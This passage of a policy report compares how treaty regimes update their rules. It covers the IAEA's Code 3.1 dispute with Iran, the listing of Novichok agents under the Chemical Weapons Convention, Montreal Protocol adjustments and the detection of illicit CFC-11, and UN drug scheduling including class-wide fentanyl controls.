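| February 2003 to March 2007 | Yes | Letter to the IAEA after Natanz |
| March 2007 to January 2016 | No | Suspension after UN sanctions |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Yes | The 2015 deal |
| Since February 2021 | No | American withdrawal from the deal |

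Other states adopted the change with much less trouble. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified code. Iran has publicly announced several new reactors since 2021 without sending the agency early design information for any of them. The Board updated the rule within months, and it has worked for nearly every state, but not for Iran, whose new plants most worry other governments.

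### What inspectors have seen since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that on the same day Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month.

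No inspector has seen the Isfahan plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Under the modified code, Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors could have known its location and layout well before the war. Iran has not told the agency whether the plant contained nuclear material. If the plant did, Iran's notice came too late even under the 180-day rule.

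The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick if enriched further, and that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived the strikes.

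Inspectors regained some access and then lost it again. Iran's president signed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a procedure for inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the plants that the bombing had missed, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution noting that the Security Council's old resolutions, which include a demand that Iran apply the modified code, had come back into force on 28 September. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day the Board adopted its resolution. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped its remaining inspections.

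The IAEA returned in June 2026, but only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, describes further visits to Bushehr in September and October and none elsewhere, according to the Persian text in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is or whether enrichment has stopped. It has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021.

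The agency watches from outside the country using commercial satellite pictures, which have shown damaged buildings and regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. In October Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but none of this is evidence that it has.

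Iran justifies refusing access mainly on security grounds, not Code 3.1. It argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens further attacks, and that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, describes this fear at length. The concern is understandable for a country whose inspected plants have been bombed twice. The IAEA replies that a state can never suspend its safeguards agreement. In September 2026, its Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

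### Whether discovery worked without the rule

A defender of the system could say that the quarrel over Code 3.1 mattered little. Outsiders learned of both Natanz and Fordow before either plant had enriched any uranium. Both then operated under inspection, which is why the IAEA could measure Iran's stockpile so closely until June 2025. In *How Effective Are IAEA Safeguards?*, Young-Stewart (2017) partly supports this view. He finds that the agency missed Iran's hidden work for more than a decade but did considerably better between 2003 and 2006, when it had foreign intelligence and open sources, and that its findings gave European governments time to negotiate.

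This account of the two plants is fair, but an opposition group revealed Natanz, and inspectors depended on outside help for much of what followed. Judging discovery by the sites that came to light is also risky. Israeli agents took part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and FDD lists places in the files that the IAEA had not known about, including a tunnel complex at the Parchin military site that was probably meant for making weapon components. FDD wanted tougher inspections and had reason to stress such gaps, though it also cites Harvard researchers who found the programme more advanced than previously known. The archive weakens the claim that discovery works, but it does not prove that the code would have helped, because no government would declare a weapons workshop under either version of Code 3.1.

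The Isfahan enrichment plant is better evidence that the code is valuable. Iran disclosed the plant without being caught, but so late that a single day's delay left the IAEA unable to find it.

### Eleven years to accept the rule, four to drop it

The delay in discovery depends on what counts as the start. Iran said in 2003 that its centrifuge research had begun about five years earlier, which would be about four years before Natanz was exposed. The uranium it imported in 1991 went unreported for about twelve years. The drafters of both codes already knew about centrifuge technology, and, as in Iraq, the duty to report applied whichever process the state chose.

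The Board changed the rule ten years before anyone outside Iran had usable evidence of the Natanz plant, so there was no amendment delay in that case. Iran took from 1992 to February 2003 to accept the change, and the IAEA considers it legally bound since then. But by its own account, Iran has applied the modified code for only a little over nine of the 34 years since the Board adopted it.

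## Novichok and the chemical weapons lists

For eleven years Iran could refuse the IAEA's new rule on declaring plants, because the rule bound only states that agreed to it. By contrast, the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997, can change its technical lists by a simplified procedure, and the changes bind every member, including any that opposed them. Members used this procedure to list the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The new entries took effect 27 months after the attack. Within three months of that, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still unlisted.

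### A general ban and three lists

Under Article II of the Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and even then the type and quantity must fit the purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. The ban also covers poisons invented after the Convention took effect in 1997.

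Since inspectors cannot measure intentions, the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which states developed as weapons and which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry uses some of them in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

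The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. A member may run one small production plant, one facility for research on protection, and other laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must describe each site to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the Convention. It must also report every year what each site has made and plans to make. OPCW inspectors visit the sites. Members must also report any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical to another member.

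The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), so it is misleading to call them a list of banned chemicals, as journalists often do. A member must declare any chemical weapon it has, listed or not, but it has to report a small laboratory's legitimate work with a poison only if the poison is on a schedule. Novichok was not on one before June 2020, so a laboratory that made a little to test gas masks generally had nothing to report. Making it for an assassination violated the Convention, but routine inspectors had no reason to visit either kind of laboratory.

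### Why Novichok stayed off the lists

Soviet chemists worked on the Novichok agents from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, wrote in the Moscow press in September 1992 that it had produced a new and more powerful nerve agent. The Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. Negotiators in Geneva finished the Convention's text the month his article appeared, and governments began signing it in January 1993. Schedule 1 did not include the new agents and stayed unchanged until 2020.

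Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, draws partly on his own years as an OPCW official. He recounts that the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, considered the new agents in 2011. By then Mirzayanov had published a memoir with more technical detail, and several handbooks had described such chemicals. But the descriptions were inconsistent, many had no supporting experimental data, and nobody could independently verify that they matched what Soviet laboratories had made. When the Director-General asked the board again in 2018, there was still no such information.

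The board's caution was reasonable for scientists who had only open literature, but governments may have known more. Britain identified the Salisbury chemical within eight days of the attack, which suggests that its scientists already had some idea of what to look for. Any member could have proposed listing the agents after 1997, but none did until 2018. Members may have feared that an official description would help other states or terrorists make the agents.

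The unverified accounts were at least partly right. In 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and one of them matched a type that the open literature had long associated with Novichok. Diplomats from the three countries said the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the two families.

### Seven months from the attack to a proposal

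On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter collapsed in Salisbury. Both survived. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council on 13 March that Russia was "highly likely" responsible, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its materials. Britain also said that Russia had failed for many years to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected these claims.

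An OPCW team collected its own samples, and several independent laboratories tested them. The OPCW published a summary of the results on 12 April, which confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not use the word Novichok. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

On 4 April, Guatemala had raised the possibility of changing the schedules. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft a change. Neither country made a formal proposal, and Kelle writes that those calling for a change had not fully realised that only a member could start the procedure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a formal proposal on 16 October, six months after Russia's suggestion. Some of that time was useful, because the Scientific Advisory Board gave its advice only in July and the sponsors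 had to work out which chemicals to include.

### Article XV, step by step

Article XV of the Convention treats amendments differently from technical changes. To amend the main text, members must hold a special conference at which nobody votes against the amendment, and every member that votes for it must then ratify it. A change to the schedules needs neither the conference nor the ratifications. The procedure is a rapid-update mechanism with fixed time limits:

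1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 members, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within 90 days.
4. If any member objects, the annual conference of all members decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
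5. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval.

The joint proposal moved quickly at first. The Director-General found no obstacle to listing the two families, and the Council approved the proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

Russia had meanwhile submitted a package of five groups of chemicals, but the OPCW's staff concluded that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia refused to withdraw it, according to a Canadian diplomat cited in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019). The Council voted the package down on 25 February.

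On 9 April, a few days before the period for objections ended, Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's own proposal. Sanders-Zakre, in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, dates Russia's objection to 10 April and quotes Russia as complaining that the joint proposal was "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". The British ambassador called Russia's objection a cynical attempt to weaken the OPCW.

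Both proposals had to wait for the conference in November. Russia eventually dropped the disputed group, but the sponsors of the joint proposal declined to merge the two texts. On 27 November the conference adopted both together by consensus.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | – |
| OPCW confirms the chemical | 12 April 2018 | 39 |
| Formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 187 |
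| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Executive Council approves | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Conference adopts | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Director-General announces approval | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The change entered into force 826 days, or 27 months, after the attack and almost 20 months after the proposal. Kelle gives the date as 20 June 2020, but the OPCW's notice gives 7 June, 180 days after the announcement.

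### What one objection cost

If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have been final in mid-April 2019 and in force by about mid-October, so Russia's objection delayed it by almost eight months. Sanders-Zakre counted the 180 days from the Council's decision in January, which would have brought the new entries into force in July 2019 and made the delay almost eleven months. However, the OPCW counts from the Director-General's announcement that a change has final approval.

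The conference also adopted Russia's four remaining groups, two of which added chemicals that the joint proposal did not cover. Russia could argue that the delay therefore improved the list, but it could have got the same result without objecting, by dropping the disputed group in February instead of later that year.

The six months between Russia's suggestion and the formal proposal delayed the new entries nearly as much as the objection did. If a member had made the proposal on 18 April 2018 and nobody had objected, the entries would have come into force around mid-April 2019, 13 months after the attack, assuming the same procedure and pace. Nine of those months would still have been compulsory waiting, first for objections and then for members to prepare.

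Members needed some of that preparation time to check their national laws and find out whether any of their laboratories worked with the new entries. The Convention does not say when a member must declare an existing site after its chemicals join Schedule 1, so the OPCW's staff derived a deadline from the ordinary reporting calendar. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set it at 2 October 2020, the date by which members had to report the work they planned for 2021. Reports on work done since 7 June 2020 were due by 31 March 2021.

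Nobody outside the OPCW knows how many members had anything to report. Kelle infers that some did, because the organisation added several of the chemicals to its handbook and to its analytical database, which holds the reference data that laboratories compare samples with. The Council approved new data for the database in March 2021 and March 2022, three and four years after Salisbury.

Listing a chemical also makes some violations easier to prove. If inspectors find a Schedule 1 chemical at a site that should have reported it, they can usually record a violation without proving what the chemical was for. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 does the same for a nuclear plant under construction.

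### The attack on Navalny in 2020

Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia on 20 August 2020, ten and a half weeks after the new entries took effect. He was soon in hospital in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. On 6 October, the OPCW reported finding a nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules, though it combined features of chemicals in two of the new entries.

There is no public evidence that the attackers read the new list and chose an agent just outside it. They may have used whatever was available, and published accounts of the Soviet agents had already described chemicals of the same broad type. Using an unlisted agent also gained them little, because it was just as illegal and the OPCW's laboratories identified the agent anyway.

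Other governments struggled to get an answer from Russia. Russia first proposed that OPCW experts visit to help clarify the case. The Director-General repeatedly said a team was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put four questions to Russia under Article IX of the Convention, which lets one member ask another to clear up a doubt about compliance. Russia, which had urged Britain to use that procedure after Salisbury, replied within days with a long set of documents that did not answer the questions. It also accused France, Germany, Sweden and Britain of misusing the Convention. In November, 55 members repeated the request.

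Article IX also allows members to request a challenge inspection, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. Kelle doubts that one could have done much to prove who poisoned Navalny, because inspectors arriving a year later would have had little to find, and he expects that it would have divided the members further.

### Navalny's death and a toxin from frogs

Navalny died in a Russian prison on 16 February 2024. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. The *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), says poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death and argues that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because Navalny was in its custody.

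The five governments relied on their own analyses. Britain still used the words "highly likely" in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026. Russia, which had attributed the death to natural causes, called the accusation "absurd insinuations", according to the Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*.

Epibatidine is on none of the three schedules. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), Russia's ambassador to the OPCW said the organisation could not discuss it because toxins fall under a separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. This argument is weak, because Schedule 1 has included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, since 1997, and the Convention's definition of a toxic chemical covers chemicals whatever their origin. The two treaties overlap, and the five governments accuse Russia of breaking both.

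Members have again asked questions rather than demanded an inspection. In March 2026 the Czech Republic (2026) supported a request for clarification under Article IX. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington institute, complained in February that members had so far responded to Russia's use of chemical weapons only by issuing statements, requesting clarification and excluding Russia from co-chairing the Executive Council. The European Union has since imposed sanctions on six Russian scientists over chemical weapons work that it says included epibatidine, according to Politis' *EU Sanctions Six Russian Scientists Over Chemical Weapons Programme*.

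### Whether lists can support a general ban

Kelle concludes from the 2020 attack that no list of chemical weapons will ever be complete. He still considers the schedules useful for verification, but not enough to deal with the whole threat of chemical weapons. He wanted members to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their May 2023 review conference and make clear that it covers assassinations as well as wars. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

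The gap in the lists arguably did little harm, because using these poisons as weapons was illegal throughout. The United States restricted exports to Russia in August 2018 and the European Union sanctioned the alleged Salisbury attackers in January 2019, both well before Novichok was on any schedule.

That reply is convincing about the law, but it does not help an inspector who comes across an unfamiliar chemical. Kelle asks how anyone checking compliance can know that an unlisted chemical is meant as a weapon, and routine inspections provide no good way to tell. Even with a perfect list, they might not have caught the attackers, because an assassination takes very little poison and a government planning one would be unlikely to report the laboratory.

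Stefano Costanzi, a chemist, and Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons, argue that the schedules should cover whole families of related chemicals, as some drug laws do, so that a small change to a molecule does not take it off the list. The joint proposal took this approach, and Kelle estimates that its two families include some 300 billion possible molecules even on a restrictive count, compared with seven in Russia's versions of the same families.

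The attack on Navalny supports their case. One of Russia's proposals added a single chemical to Schedule 1 without its relatives, and the agent used on Navalny appears to have been one of those relatives. Costanzi and Koblentz therefore recommend listing the whole family. Broad drafting has worked before, when an older entry on Schedule 2 happened to include some of the chemicals in the 2018 proposals.

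Broad entries have drawbacks. Russia pointed out that some molecules in the joint proposal's families might not be very toxic, in which case members would be applying their strictest controls to fairly harmless substances. Families are also hard for non-chemists to use, because a customs officer cannot look up a name in a list of 300 billion. Software can check whether a molecule fits a family's definition, but Kelle notes that members would first have to agree on how to test and approve such tools.

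Listing chemicals by family still covers only those that resemble something the drafters had in mind. No family of Novichok agents, however wide, would include epibatidine, the poison that the five governments say killed Navalny in 2024. Costanzi and Koblentz's proposal would probably have covered the poison used on him in 2020, but it only partly answers Kelle's objection.

### The OPCW's work on AI and toxins

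Software that predicts the properties of molecules could make it easier to find poisons that no schedule covers. The OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, and a temporary working group of the Scientific Advisory Board began work on 1 January 2025, according to the OPCW (2025). The group's topics included the prediction and production of chemicals, the reliability of data, and the use of simulations in training. It also looked for ways AI could help the OPCW.

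The group finished its 120-page report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026, after 15 months, and made 16 recommendations. According to slides that the OPCW (2026) published on the report, laboratories using AI may not show the traditional signs of a weapons programme. If so, adding chemicals to the schedules would not be enough, because inspectors also need to know what a suspicious laboratory looks like.

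Such a change would fit the pacing explanation better than the poisonings do. The Novichok agents came from a Soviet programme that was about twenty years old when governments signed the Convention, and chemists published the identity of epibatidine in 1992. No public information about the attacks suggests that anyone used AI to find or make the poison.

The OPCW is also trying to get better at identifying poisons, whether or not they are listed. In October 2026 Britain backed a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The network would help investigators after an attack, when the general-purpose criterion applies and the schedules hardly matter. Britain also wants members to update the inspection system at the next review conference in 2028.

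### Twenty years to find, two to list

How long discovery took depends on whether Britain is right about Russia's programme, which Russia denies. If it is, the secret work began in the 1970s and violated the Convention from December 1997, when Russia became bound by it. Other governments had usable evidence in April 2018, once the OPCW's laboratories had confirmed the identity of the Salisbury chemical, so discovery took more than twenty years. Mirzayanov had publicly described the programme 25 years before the laboratories' finding, but the OPCW could not verify his account.

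The amendment took effect on 7 June 2020, just under 26 months after the laboratory results. The IAEA took about six and a half years to bring the Additional Protocol into force in a single country.

The new entries legally bound every member on the same day, with no delay for acceptance, including Russia, which had objected to half of them. By contrast, Iraq took fifteen years to accept the Additional Protocol, and Egypt still refuses it. But a state can be bound by a rule and still report dishonestly. According to FDD, the United States believes that Russia still has a chemical weapons programme it has not declared.

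## Ozone and drug control: treaties that change their rules faster

The parties to the chemical weapons treaty can change its lists without ratification, yet they took 27 months to add Novichok. The rules on ozone and drugs change more often. The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, have adjusted its limits at seven meetings, mostly to tighten them, and governments add drugs to the UN's lists almost every year. Both systems rely on lists, and people have evaded both. Someone secretly went on making a gas that had been on the Montreal Protocol's list from the start, and drug makers have kept moving to substances that governments had not yet listed.

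### Adjustments and amendments

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) controls only the substances named in its annexes. Each party reports how much of these substances it makes, imports and exports. The treaty does not count as production whatever a party destroys by approved methods or uses up as raw material for other chemicals. No international inspectors check the figures.

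The parties can change the limits on a listed substance through an adjustment. The treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting of the parties, who must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN sends out formal notice.

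In practice the last stage takes eight to ten months, as three early adjustments show. The dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 |
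| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 |

The extra two to four months passed before the UN sent the notice. Including the six months' warning before the meeting, the whole procedure takes 14 to 16 months, compared with almost 20 for the Novichok proposal.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists decisions from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In 1987, developed countries had promised only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Through these adjustments, the parties lowered that limit to zero from 1996, except for agreed essential uses and some production for developing countries. They ended the production for developing countries from 2010.

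Adding a substance to the annexes requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The latest example is the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The parties adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016. It received the twentieth ratification it needed on 17 November 2017 and entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Story*.

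On that day it covered only the 65 countries that had ratified it, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists 169 ratifications by 31 October 2025, and a year later 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified. allAfrica's *Rwanda* names the other 22, including Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Ukraine. An Iranian official said in November 2026 that American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure had delayed ratification, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

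Negotiation, as well as ratification, slowed the Kigali Amendment. The parties took seven years from the first proposal to agree on a text, and it took another three to enter into force. Several large developing countries resisted at first. A faster procedure would not have settled whether an ozone treaty should cover gases that do not deplete the ozone layer, or who should pay for the substitutes.

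Funding has helped win countries' consent. Under the Protocol, richer countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries meet their obligations. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, allAfrica reports. The fund had $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

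### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so the air still contains it long after the factories have closed. But its concentration should fall, and the decline should have sped up after 2002 as the old foam ran out of gas.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, analysed measurements from remote stations run by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

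A slower decline in CFC-11 can mean that more of it is entering the air or that the upper atmosphere is destroying less of it. Montzka and colleagues had two reasons to think that more was entering. The first was that the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent. Most industry is in the north and air takes time to cross the equator, so new emissions raise the concentration in the north relative to the south. The second reason came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of the other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Earlier samples did not show this pattern for CFC-11.

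In a simple model, these measurements implied average emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016. That is a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000), or about 25 per cent. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. More detailed simulations suggested that unusual winds in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the rise.

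That doubt has since shrunk. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, corrected for the winds and compared slightly different periods, 2008 to 2012 and 2014 to 2018. They again found a rise of 13,000 tonnes, this time with a margin of 7,000 tonnes.

Montzka and colleagues concluded in 2018 that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it. Leaks from old foam could have explained the emissions only if the share of gas escaping from old products each year had doubled in 15 years. If the demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in the rich countries that used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions had been falling.

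### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Stations closer to the source narrowed down the location. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced the increase mainly to the area around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station near enough.

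The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, independently investigated Chinese foam factories in 2018 and exposed what EIA (2021) describes as "massive illegal use" of CFC-11. Its findings helped to explain what the gas was used for, which air samples could not show.

China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Chinese inspectors searched for illegal plants in late 2018 and 2019 but found only small amounts of production compared with what the atmospheric findings implied.

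Emissions nevertheless fell quickly, dropping by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019 to 52,000 tonnes, about the level before the rise. In eastern China they were down to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, from about 7,200 before 2013, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The region accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The pattern at Mauna Loa disappeared in autumn 2019, before the pandemic closed any factories.

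The difference between the hemispheres began to shrink around mid-2018, within months of the first paper. Winds make the timing uncertain, so the change does not prove that publication made producers stop. Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. Some producers may also have closed before inspectors reached them, which would fit the small amounts inspectors found.

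CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the episode the Protocol's first known substantive violation. No change to the rules would have prevented it, because CFC-11 had been on the Protocol's list since 1987 and the limit on making it for foam was already zero. Technology had not outpaced the rules either, since engineers had known how to make the gas since before the Second World War.

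Scientists could detect the CFC-11 production without knowing which factories were responsible, which process they used or what they had told their government, because CFC-11 from any process ends up in the atmosphere. The IAEA had no comparable way of detecting Iraq's Tarmiya plant from outside.

### What air samples leave open

Detection came late. Most of the gas used in foam stays in the foam, so emissions show only part of what factories have made. Montzka and colleagues estimate unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. By the start of 2020, products made with the gas held an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, which will leak for years whatever governments do now. If production has stayed low, the harm to the ozone layer should still be limited.

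Another gas, HFC-23, shows why air measurements also need a clear rule. It is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and the Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it. A technical panel of the Protocol estimates that all known sources emitted between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes a year after 2020. Air measurements imply about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, according to EFCTC, a European industry body. Emissions from eastern China alone were several times what China reported for the whole country.

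This gap looks as striking as the one for CFC-11, but it is much harder to call a violation, because parties must limit HFC-23 emissions from these factories only "to the extent practicable". The head of the Ozone Secretariat told Inside Climate News that neither the Protocol nor the parties' decisions define the phrase (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*). Incinerators can destroy 99 per cent of the gas or more, yet a factory that destroys much less may be within the rules. The discrepancy was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, KT Press reports.

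For CFC-11, by contrast, the parties could not dispute how much was allowed, so any sustained new source of this size was evidence that somebody had broken the rules, though they could still argue about who was responsible.

### How the UN lists a drug

Drug control relies on quick listing far more than the ozone treaty does. The UN conventions of 1961 and 1971 require their parties to restrict the drugs they list to medical and scientific use. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes a new entry, and WHO experts assess how dangerous and addictive the drug is and whether doctors need it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 elected states, then votes, usually in March.

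Under the 1961 convention, which covers opioids, the Commission can add a drug by simple majority. The decision takes effect for each party when it receives the notice, although a party can ask another UN body to review it. The 1971 convention, which covers stimulants, hallucinogens and sedatives, requires a vote of two-thirds of the Commission's members, and the decision normally takes effect after 180 days. In exceptional cases, a state may decline some of the 1971 controls, but it must keep a minimum. Neither convention requires states to ratify a new entry.

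For example, isotonitazene, a strong synthetic opioid, was on sale in Europe by April 2019, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed it in April 2021. Two years is fast for a UN treaty body, but a drug seller can order a different substance within weeks. Police also cannot act on the listing until their own country's law includes the drug. Some governments add a drug years before the UN does, and others well after.

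The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counts new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that may threaten public health but fall outside the two conventions. Governments had reported more than 1,200 of them by the end of 2023. UNODC's *World Drug Report* for 2023 counts 618 on the market in 2021, 87 of them new. The Commission listed eight substances in 2021. The next year's report counts 566 on the market in 2022, 44 of them new.

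These counts make the Commission look further behind than it is. Many of the new substances turn up in a few seizures and disappear, and the WHO's experts choose the ones causing the most harm. The counts also depend on how many countries have laboratories that can recognise an unfamiliar drug. But the lists themselves cause some of the turnover. Once a government bans a popular product, sellers have a reason to replace it with a chemically similar one that is still legal.

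### Controlling fentanyl's relatives as a class

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use for pain and anaesthesia, and it has been under international control since the 1960s. A small change to its molecule can produce a drug with similar effects that is not on any list of controlled drugs. In 2013 one such drug killed at least fourteen people in Rhode Island. Others followed, many from Chinese suppliers who sold them online and posted them abroad in small parcels.

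China at first banned fentanyl-type drugs one by one and had listed 25 of them. In December 2018, Xi Jinping promised Donald Trump that China would control the whole group. From 1 May 2019, Chinese law covered any substance that matched a general description of fentanyl's structure, including ones nobody had yet made. The United States had adopted a temporary class-wide ban in February 2018, and Congress made it permanent in July 2025.

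For these drugs, class-wide control seems to have worked. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American ban in 2021. It found that law enforcement's encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by about 90 per cent between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. New fentanyl-related substances also became rare in Europe.

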